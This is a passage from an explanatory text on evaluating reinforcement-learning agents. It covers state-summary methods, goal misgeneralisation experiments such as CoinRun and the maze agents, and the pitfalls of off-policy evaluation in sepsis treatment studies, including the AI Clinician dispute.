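They then used constructed states to find out which deviations mattered. Turning the car by 4° at the entrance to a junction, but only towards one side, made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. The side differed between models. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. In a second experiment, they corrected the plans on failed turns by the car's heading error. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, while corrections of the same size in a random direction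 rescued only 3. These experiments are much better evidence that heading errors cause failures than a plot of heading errors on failed runs would be.

Success on constructed states doesn't always carry over to states the agent reaches by itself, though. Gao and colleagues trained their own model to recover from deliberate pushes at junctions. It completed 23 of 27 turns after a push, compared with 14 for a control model trained for equally long without the new data. But when the model drove by itself, its pass rate on turns was no higher than the control's on any of the three simulators, and was 17 percentage points lower on one. Removing the training data labelled in states the model itself had reached, as in DAgger, lowered its pass rate by 9 to 15 points on all three.

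### HIGHLIGHTS: showing states where a choice matters

Nobody can watch every state from thousands of runs, so a person has to judge an agent from a small selection. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm by Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, selects states in which the choice of action makes a large difference. It defines the importance of a state as

I(s) = the largest Q(s,a) − the smallest Q(s,a),

using the agent's own value estimates. With exact values, the importance in the six-cell grid is 8 for B, 6.1 for D, 1.9 for F and 1.7 for E, so a summary with room for two states would show B and D.

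The algorithm runs the agent and calculates the importance of each state. When a state is more important than the least important one in the collection, the algorithm replaces the old state with the new one and saves a short clip around it. In Amir and Amir's experiments, it ran for 50 games of Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 states each, spaced to avoid overlap. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one in the collection and keeps the more important of the two, so that the summary doesn't fill up with versions of the same scene.

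Amir and Amir made summaries of three agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and asked people which of two agents they would choose to play for them. In the first study, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In the second, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had its clearest advantage over HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair, the two agents with the least training. People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy.

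*From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study, but the HIGHLIGHTS importance formula can rate a state as important because of one terrible action that no agent would take. In the ten-cell corridor, every cell has an importance of at least 30 because of the pit beside it. A later version of the formula subtracts the second-best action's value from the best action's, which gives 1 in every cell. But this version gives zero when two actions tie for best, even if every other action is disastrous.

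Another problem is that HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own values. An agent that hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous will give all its actions similar values there, so HIGHLIGHTS will leave out the state a person most needs to see. When a reference with reliable values is available, its Q* is a better basis for selecting states.

Other methods use criteria besides importance. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds criteria to the difference in values. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) chooses states from which a learning algorithm could reconstruct the rest of the policy, and tests the result by asking people to predict the agent's actions in states they haven't seen. States chosen this way are useful for describing what an agent usually does, but they may leave out a rare exception with serious consequences.

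### DISAGREEMENTS: showing where two policies part

Separate summaries of two agents may show both doing the same thing in the same important states. They may also show different states, and then the viewer can't tell what either agent would have done in the states shown for the other. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) introduces an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that shows both agents' behaviour from the same state.

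1. One agent, the leader, plays. At every step, the program asks the other agent what it would do.
2. When the two choose different actions, the program saves the state and lets the second agent play on from there for a few steps (five in the game Frogger, ten in a highway simulation).
3. The program returns to the saved state, and the leader continues until the next disagreement.
4. After ten such runs, the agents swap roles, since the leader determines which states come up.
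5. The program ranks the disagreements by how far apart the two branches end in value, and shows the top five as clips with both agents on screen.

For step 5, the program rescales each agent's values to between 0 and 1 and adds them together. A large score means that, by the two agents' combined estimates, one branch ended in a much better state than the other. The agents may firmly disagree about whether to pass a car on the left or the right, but the disagreement scores low if both branches soon lead to the same place.

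In the first user study, 74 people compared Frogger agents in pairs and tried to identify the better one. The best of the three agents averaged 110,000 points, and the other two averaged 50,000 and 55,000. People who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries did significantly better on all three pairs than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Many who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because of a single clip in which its frog jumped back and forth between logs.

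In the second study, 45 people judged which of two highway agents had more of a certain trait, and the results were less conclusive. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better on one pair of agents, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. People had no clear preference between the methods, and neither study found a difference in confidence.

Amitai and Amir compared trained agents with each other, but one of the two can be a reference policy. The clips show what the reference would have done in the agent's situations when the agent leads, and where the agent would leave the ideal path when the reference leads. The ranking leaves out rewards collected along the way. For example, if the agent goes up from D in the six-cell grid and the reference goes right, both branches end in an exit, where nothing more can be earned, so the value difference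 is zero even though one branch earned 2 and the other 10. Adding each branch's discounted rewards to the discounted value of its last state corrects this.

Agents may also disagree because they have different priorities, not because one is mistaken. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built on DISAGREEMENTS to separate the two. They attribute a disagreement to preference if both agents are confident in their choices, value the starting state similarly, and place similar values on their own outcomes a few steps later. The method is meant for cases such as merging into another lane, where a cautious agent pulls in behind another vehicle and one that prioritises speed accelerates to get in front.

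These conditions rely on the agents' own estimates, so an incompetent agent that rates bad outcomes as acceptable can be mistaken for one with different preferences. The confidence measure also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the better of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the measure gives 73% confidence, below the suggested threshold of 80%. Multiplying all the rewards by ten raises it to over 99.9% without changing the agent's behaviour. A reference's Q* can settle many cases, because if both actions have zero per-step regret under the intended reward, neither agent made a mistake.

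### Showing frequency beside severity

Selecting states by importance misrepresents how often errors happen. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 trips of 100 steps each, and each trip includes one road crossing.

| Error | Times in 1,000 trips | Loss each time | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapes the kerb | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Steps out in front of a car | 5 | 100 | 500 |

A five-clip summary ranked by per-step regret would show the robot stepping in front of a car in every clip. A viewer could easily conclude that it does this at most crossings, when it does so at one in 200. The summary would also leave out the kerb, which accounts for 80% of the total loss.

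HIGHLIGHTS could mislead in the opposite direction, because it ranks states by how much the robot could lose, not how much it did lose. If all crossings look equally important, there is a 97.5% chance that all five clips show safe crossings, which would make the robot look perfectly reliable. Amir and Amir recognise the general problem and recommend that summaries show how likely each state is, so that people don't give single events too much or too little weight.

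The simplest fix is a caption on each clip, such as "5 errors in 1,000 crossings, loss of 100 each". A scatter plot can show this for all kinds of error at once, with the number of errors per 1,000 trips on one axis and the average loss per error on the other. With logarithmic scales on both axes, kinds of error with the same total loss lie on a diagonal line, so a reader can see that kerb scrapes cause more loss in total and that stepping in front of a car is worse each time. A few randomly chosen clips, labelled as random, would also show what an ordinary trip looks like.

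If checking every state against the reference is impractical, it is still possible to check a larger share of the important states, as long as the error rate is corrected for the uneven sampling. For example, someone might check all 1,000 crossings and a random 1,000 of the other 99,000 states, and find 5 errors at crossings and 20 elsewhere. Dividing 25 errors by 2,000 checks gives an error rate of 1.25%, which is too low. Only one in 99 of the other states was checked, so each error found there represents 99. The corrected estimate is 5 + 20 × 99 = 1,985 errors in 100,000 states, or about 2%.

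Even a large check can miss rare errors. If nobody finds an error in 1,000 crossings, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If each error loses 100, the loss could be up to 300 per 1,000 trips. The caption "no errors in 1,000 crossings" is therefore more informative than "no errors".

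## Finding out which goal the agent learned

In the six-cell grid, an agent that heads for the green exit and one that heads for the top right corner act identically as long as the green exit is in that corner. The green exit is also the farther exit from the start in D, so the agent could instead have learned to head for the farther exit. Recording more runs on the training grid can't show which of the three goals the agent learned, however accurately someone measures the regret.

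*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines a level (one layout of an environment) as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one, and as distinguishing otherwise. The reward can penalise an agent for pursuing the unintended goal only on distinguishing levels, so an agent that trains almost entirely on non-distinguishing levels can learn the unintended goal even if the reward is correct.

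*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) defines goal misgeneralisation by comparing the agent's behaviour with ideal policies. In training, the behaviour approximately matches the ideal policies for both the intended and the unintended goal. In the new environment, it matches only the ideal policy for the unintended goal.

### Building environments where the goals differ

New environments can resolve this kind of partial identifiability if they separate features that occurred together in training. The candidate goals come from those features, which may be a colour, a place, a direction of travel, or an object that the agent had to collect on the way. Each candidate goal is written as a reward function, and solving the new environments under that function gives the ideal policy for that goal. In the grid, it is enough to swap the two exits and to move the start to F. These are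 the ideal first moves, where "farther" means farther from the starting cell.

| Environment | Green exit | Top right exit | Farther exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grid, start in D | right | right | right |
| Exits swapped, start in D | up | right | right |
| Exits as in training, start in F | up | up | left |
| Exits swapped, start in F | left | up | left |

The second and third rows together distinguish all three goals. An agent that goes up in the second row and left in the third fits none of them, so the list of goals is incomplete. The last row is a check, because a goal chosen from the other rows should also predict the agent's move there.

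On full runs, the plot shows the agent's actions beside those of each ideal policy in the states the agent visits, and regret is calculated separately for each goal. If an agent heads for the top right exit after the swap, its regret is zero for the goal of reaching that exit. For the goal of reaching the green exit, it earns 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 instead of 10, a regret of 8.38. The zero matters as much as the 8.38 because it shows that the agent can still navigate.

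Some distinguishing levels make poor tests. If walls block every route from the agent's starting position to the top right corner, all policies are equally good for that goal, so the agent's moves are no evidence of whether it learned that goal. If one target lies on the way to another, the agent will reach the first target whichever one it was heading for.

### The coin and the end of the level

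Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They then tested it on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

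The agent still picked up many coins by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among three rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent retrained to seek the coin | 71.70% |

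The standard agent's 59% is less than a quarter of the way from the random policy's score to that of the agent that sought coins, so it is weak evidence that the standard agent often went for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think its small lead over the random policy may come from avoiding monsters and lava. They also found it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

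A baseline with the same skills as the agent would be fairer than random moves, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have slightly affected its behaviour.

These results fit "go right", but the agent could also have learned to head for the tall wall that was next to the coin in training. To test which goal it had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which fits moving right but not heading for the wall.

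Inferring the agent's goal from its own value estimates would have given the wrong answer. Its network has one output that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates the value of each state during training. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to it. Someone relying on the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

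The amount of variety needed in training may differ between environments. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where Langosco and colleagues had trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until they spread the cheese over quite a large region.

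### Colour, shape and a colour channel

In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. This suggests that it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that shrinking the image for the agent made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time, so some of the preference for gems could have been a failure to see the line. They then built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

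When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents chose the line over the yellow gem. An image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. They conclude that each agent had learned to find the yellow line mainly through one channel. An agent that used the green channel would follow a green line, which looks like a preference for shape if colour and shape are the only explanations considered. The channel explanation is incomplete, because in tests on a black background, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

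Their plots show each agent's preference and competence as a single dot. One axis is the share of runs on which the agent reached one object first, and the other is the average length of its runs. Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, while random movement took 96. When one object was invisible, an agent still stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the other, so a share of 80% counts as a full preference.

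The learned goal can also differ between agents trained in exactly the same way. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. So testing one agent doesn't establish which goal another training run would produce.

### Separating a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent that misses the cheese in a new maze may be pursuing a different goal, or it may be lost. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (July 2025) measures the agent's return on both goals to tell these cases apart.

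| What the agent learned | Intended goal, non-distinguishing levels | Intended goal, distinguishing levels | Other goal, distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | High | High | Low, apart from accidents |
| The other goal | High | Low | High |
| Skills that fail in new levels | High | Low | Low |

The experiments used three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and could be anywhere in distinguishing ones. In the second, the cheese was either on a dish or apart from it. In the third, the mouse needed a key to open each chest, and only chests gave reward. Training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

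With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mixture in the first and third worlds, and about 1% in the second. Below those shares, they still did well on non-distinguishing levels and scored highly on the wrong goal in distinguishing ones, so they did not lack skill. The third world has no simple second goal to score, so the experimenters counted the keys the mouse was carrying and took more than three as a sign that it valued keys too highly.

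These thresholds depend on the design. For example, the experimenters encoded the dish six times in the agent's input to make it an easier goal to learn than the cheese.

The problem would barely show on a learning curve. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent that earns nothing on those levels and plays the rest perfectly has an average return at most 0.01 below the optimum. The study's proof that an agent can perform nearly optimally in training with the wrong goal rests on the same idea.

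The study's proposed remedy is to train on levels where the agent's regret is high. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in distinguishing levels, so its training includes more of them. In the first world, all the regret-based methods tested produced agents that sought the cheese when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. But these methods need a good estimate of the best possible return. Calculating that return exactly meant finding the shortest path to the cheese, or comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests. When one method used the best return seen so far instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests.

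The study also plots where the agents fail. It takes 122 levels with the same walls and starting cell, puts the cheese in a different cell in each, and colours that cell by the agent's return. Some of these maps have blind spots, where an agent that usually finds the cheese fails to reach it. The program places walls at random, so the cheese can't be reached in some levels. A low return is therefore evidence of a failure by the agent only if the best possible return in that level is high.

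### Preferences across many pairs of objects

Testing one pair of goals at a time reveals little about how an agent will behave when neither is present. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young tested 108 maze agents on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects. They ran each agent 100 times per pair and recorded which object it reached first.

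Twelve of the agents had trained on a single goal, such as a red cross. The other 96 were copies of these twelve that had then trained on a second goal, which was always red or black. The test objects included a colour and two shapes that had not appeared in any agent's training.

Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

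If A scores 1 more than B and B scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, and A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores fits an agent that usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. When Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

This is good evidence that the preferences were consistent, since the agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training. But the 89.7% measures only the direction of each preference, so an object chosen in 51% of runs counts as much as one chosen in 99%.

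Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Colour mattered more than shape for Langosco and colleagues' agent, but the mazes, objects and networks were different, and the colour-channel results show how much the exact colours can matter.

Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value and summing the values of an object's features. Training on an object raises those values until their sum reaches a target.

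In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn, all values start at zero and the target is 4. Training on red crosses gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on black crosses, cross already supplies 2 of the 4, and black and cross share the remaining 2.

| After training on | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black crosses | 2 | 3 | 1 |

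This agent would choose a red ring over a black one 73% of the time, even though its latest training goal was black. Reversing the two training stages would reverse the preference. The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. A version that used only the last stage fitted the data less well. A version that used both stages but left out their order fitted almost as well as the full model, so order explained relatively little of the overall variation.

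A list of candidate goals should therefore include goals from every stage of training. The detailed preferences are less certain to generalise, because Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change an agent's preference.

### How well any goal explains a policy

The tests so far compare an agent with particular goals. It is also possible to measure how much a goal helps to predict the agent's actions at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a goal U and an agent with policy π,

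MEG(U, π) = max over β of the average, over the agent's runs, of Σ [log π_β(aₜ|sₜ) − log(1/n)].

Here n is the number of actions, and π_β models an agent that pursues U with skill set by β. The agent acts at random when β = 0 and approaches an optimal policy as β grows. At each level of skill, it acts as randomly as it can while still earning the same expected return. MEG finds the level of skill at which pursuing U best predicts the agent's actions, then measures how much better that prediction is than a random guess.

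For a single decision, the model assigns each action a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected reward). In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also assigns 80% to that move, so the average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69.

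A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative, so the score should be reported with the sign of β. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the score, because a smaller β compensates.

If the goal is unknown, a program can search a set of possible goals for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid with a cliff, using policies that were optimal for goal regions of different sizes. As the region grew, the score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was deliberately pursuing it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, since each policy went to the nearest part of the region and a narrower goal predicted that behaviour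 better. So the highest-scoring goal was not the one the policy was optimal for.

MEG also needs environments that distinguish between the possible goals. In the original six-cell grid, the green exit and the top right exit are the same cell, so the two goals get the same score.

Langosco and colleagues test a related method that compares two explanations of a run. The agent may be trying to reach some cell, or it may be following a fixed rule that responds to the type of cell in front of it. They wrote programs to imitate different kinds of failure on a 20×20 grid. When a program went to the goal's old location, the goal-seeking explanation made its run about 8 million times more probable than the fixed rule did. When a program moved at random until it crossed a memorised route, the probability that it was seeking a goal was only 7%. The method can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from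 a lack of skill in simple cases, but they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### If the right goal is missing, or there isn't one

An agent may match one candidate goal better than the others only because the right goal isn't on the list. This happened when the candidates were colour and shape. The simple explanation failed when Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the line's colour.

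Adding more candidates until one fits doesn't solve the problem, because every policy is optimal for some reward. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. Such a goal predicts nothing new. If the agent is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure, its score will be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

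Candidate goals should describe things in the environment, and the experimenter should fix the list before the final tests. Those tests can then check whether each goal predicts the agent's choices, which they can't do for a goal fitted to the results afterwards. Software can also suggest candidates. Armstrong and colleagues' program used images from the new CoinRun levels, without rewards, to produce two possible goals, which matched reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them, but neither was "keep moving right", the goal that best fitted the behaviour of Langosco and colleagues' agent at the permeable wall.

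Some agents may have no single goal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) built mazes by hand to test a network trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. Neither "go to the corner" nor "go to the cheese" matched the network's action probabilities in every handmade maze.

| Maze | Most probable move | Fits |
|---|---|---|
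| No cheese, start away from the corner | Up, over 80% | Corner |
| Left leads towards the corner, up does not | Left, 96% | Corner |
| Cheese at the bottom left | Right, 69% | Corner |
| Mouse already in the corner, cheese at the bottom left | Down, about 51% | Neither |

In the last maze, an agent that wanted to be in the corner could have stayed there, and one that wanted the cheese would have gone left. The probability of going left was below 10%. Each row is a single maze, so the evidence is limited. The last situation was also unusual for the agent, because its training had given it little reason to travel far from the corner. It may have been confused by an unfamiliar state, or "go to the corner" may have described only its route and not what it would do on arrival.

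Describing such an agent's choices is more accurate than naming a goal. For example, the agent may usually move towards the top right corner from elsewhere in the maze, but usually leave if it starts there. Brown and Young's scores similarly record how strongly an agent favours each object, without requiring it to pursue only one. A single goal is a useful summary if it predicts new choices as well as the longer description does. Otherwise, the designers should not rely on it to predict the agent's next choices.

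## Comparing with experts or a trusted policy when the optimum is unknown

Nobody can compute the ideal treatment for a patient in intensive care, and letting an agent look for it by trial and error would be unethical. But hospitals record what clinicians did and which patients survived. Researchers have trained agents on these records and evaluated them on similar ones, using the clinicians' treatment as the reference even though nobody thinks it is optimal.

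Much of the debate about such comparisons concerns sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Besides antibiotics, clinicians give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They have no agreed rule for how much fluid or vasopressor a patient needs.

### Mortality plotted against the dose difference

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) trained a deep Q-network on the records of 17,898 patients. Every four hours, the agent chose one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The lowest level was no drug, and the other four were the quartiles of the doses that clinicians had given. The agent received a reward of 15 if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died, with smaller rewards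 along the way for signs of recovery.

The evaluation compared the policy's recommended dose with the clinician's dose at each four-hour step in a held-out test set. It grouped the steps by the difference between the two doses and plotted the share of patients in each group who died in hospital. For patients with a medium organ failure score, the curve was U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the difference was zero and rising as the difference grew in either direction.

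This looks like good evidence for the policy, because if the recommended dose is right, both larger and smaller doses should do harm. Raghu and colleagues took the curve as a sign of the policy's "potential validity", but warned that it failed for the sickest patients and that their data might leave out important factors. A less careful 2020 review, *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, described the plot as the study's policy evaluation without mentioning that problem in its summary.

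The argument only works if the patients who got the recommended dose were otherwise as ill as the patients who didn't.

### The same curve from useless policies

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested the method on plainly bad policies. Two of Raghu's co-authors, Komorowski and Leo Celi, also worked on this test. The team trained a policy on sepsis records from the same database and got the usual U-shaped curves. They then plotted, on the same axes, a policy that picks treatments at random and one that never treats anybody. Both had the same U shape, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable.

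One cause is confounding, where something affects both the treatment and the outcome. Sicker patients get larger doses and are also more likely to die. For a policy of never treating, the difference is the dose the patient received, so the curve shows that patients on large doses die more often.

Suppose clinicians give no drug to mildly ill patients, of whom 10% die, and ten units to severely ill patients, of whom 40% die. Without the drug, 50% of the severely ill would have died. If we plot mortality against the difference between the clinicians' dose and that of a policy of never treating, it is 10% at zero and 40% at ten units. The policy looks excellent because mortality is lowest where clinicians agree with it, but adopting it would raise mortality among the severely ill from 40% to 50%.

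The other cause is how the doses were grouped. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical doses at all but the top level are close to zero on the scale of the plot. Suppose the five levels are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 30 units. A patient who received 40 units is then 36 to 40 units away from every recommendation except the highest. When a policy recommends any level below the top, its difference from the clinician is therefore roughly the dose the clinician gave, and its curve nearly matches the no-treatment curve.

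Levels of equal width would reduce this second problem, but then almost all the records would fall into the lowest few levels, with very little data on the sickest patients.

### Instability between training runs

Before interpreting differences between a policy and clinicians, it helps to check whether rerunning the method produces the same policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, using an algorithm that starts from random cluster centres, and learned one treatment for each cluster. When they repeated the process four times from new random starts, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

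Picking uniformly among 25 treatments would give 4% agreement, so the runs agreed more often than chance. But a clinician who followed the first policy exactly would have disagreed with each of the others about three quarters of the time, so a map of clinicians' supposed errors would depend mostly on the random start.

A stable policy can also be wrong. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (2022), agents consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The difference persisted with other training options and a different algorithm. But all the agents learned from the same kind of records. If clinicians had stopped treatment at the family's request and the records didn't include this, every agent could make the same mistake.

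### Estimating returns from 25 patients

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from runs recorded under another. The usual method is importance sampling, which gives each recorded patient a weight:

weight = product over all steps of π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_clinician(aₜ|sₜ).

The numerator is the probability that the new policy would have chosen the recorded treatment, and the denominator is the probability that clinicians would have chosen it. The estimate is the weighted average of the recorded returns. With enough data, the estimate is correct if the clinicians' probabilities are right and the state includes everything that affected both treatment and survival.

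Most learned policies always choose the same treatment in a given state, so a single mismatch with the clinicians makes the numerator zero and the patient contributes nothing to the estimate. If the policy matches clinicians on 70% of steps, the chance of a match at every step is about 1% for a patient with 13 steps and 24% for a patient with four.

In Gottesman and colleagues' test set of 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 had any weight. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action would have used only 167 patients. The weights can also be very unequal, which makes the effective sample size smaller than these counts. The standard formula for effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. If one of 25 patients has ten times the weight of each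 of the others, the effective sample size is about nine.

The patients who keep any weight in the estimate are also unusual. With one common estimator, never treating anybody appeared to be the best policy, because only untreated patients kept any weight, and they were less ill to begin with.

Another approach is to build a model of how patients respond and calculate the policy's return in it. This avoids discarding patients, but the answer can be absurd. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, discounted by 0.95 per step, so the clinicians' 21% mortality corresponds to a return of about 30. If nobody died, the return over an average stay would be 50. The learned policy's return in the model was about 70, which would require no deaths and stays of about half the usual length. Converting a return into deaths and length of stay is an easy check that needs no new data.

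### The AI Clinician dispute

The best-known sepsis agent is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They reported that the treatments it chose had a reliably higher estimated value than clinicians' treatments, and that mortality was lowest when clinicians' doses matched its recommendations.

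Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the original paper's results, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than clinicians. They argued that importance sampling ignored the difficult cases, because a patient's death doesn't count against an agent that would have treated the patient differently from the clinicians. They also objected to the four-hour steps, because vasopressors act almost at once and a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step. The record would then show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor dose, and an agent could learn from this to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

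The dose plots also differed between the two hospital datasets. In one, patients who got about 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended had nearly twice the mortality of those who got the recommended amount. In the other, getting less fluid made no visible difference to mortality.

Jeter and colleagues then trained their own version and plotted its doses beside a clinician's for one patient. For several hours the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended target, but the agent suggested no treatment.

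In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues rejected this reproduction because it used hourly steps, a different model and 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, so it couldn't show what the AI Clinician would have done. They also called the single patient cherry-picked. These are good objections, and an example chosen after the fact is weak evidence about any policy.

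Their defence of the value estimate is less convincing. They explained that the no-drug policy scores well because the estimate keeps only the healthiest patients, and argued that the AI Clinician can't benefit this way because it recommends vasopressors more often than clinicians do. But a policy can recommend more drugs on average and still match clinicians mainly on short, easy cases. They could have addressed this directly by reporting how many patients carried weight in the estimate, how ill they were and how long they stayed.

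They also noted that in 513 of the 750 patient states, more than 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action. This rules out some reckless advice but does little to increase the sample size, since clinicians who follow a recommendation 5% of the time will follow two in a row only once in 400 attempts.

They did concede that the dose plot averaged the differences over each patient's stay, so a patient who got one litre too much and later one litre too little counted as a perfect match. Their new version adds up absolute differences, so the differences no longer cancel out. The plot is still confounded, because sicker patients get larger doses, often for longer, and so have more opportunity to accumulate a difference.

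Both sides agreed that the system was not ready to treat patients, and Komorowski and colleagues called for prospective trials.

### Whether newer studies answer the criticism

In the OVISS study (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues examined the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They trained a rule on 3,608 patients and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, while clinicians started it in 31%.

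OVISS also compares mortality between care that agrees with the policy and care that doesn't, but adjusts for severity. For each hour, it records whether the clinician's decision matched the policy's. It weights patients by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received, given their recorded condition. Patients who got an unusual treatment for their condition therefore count for more, which makes the treated and untreated groups more alike in recorded severity. After this adjustment, the odds of death were 19% lower when care agreed with the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

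OVISS also includes controls. Agreement with three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when blood lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, was associated with higher mortality. Starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock showed no clear association with mortality (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). So the method doesn't make every policy look good, which is an improvement on the U-shaped plot.

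Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, consider the simple rules too weak as baselines because current guidelines and evidence suggest starting earlier. They propose a lactate threshold of 2 instead.

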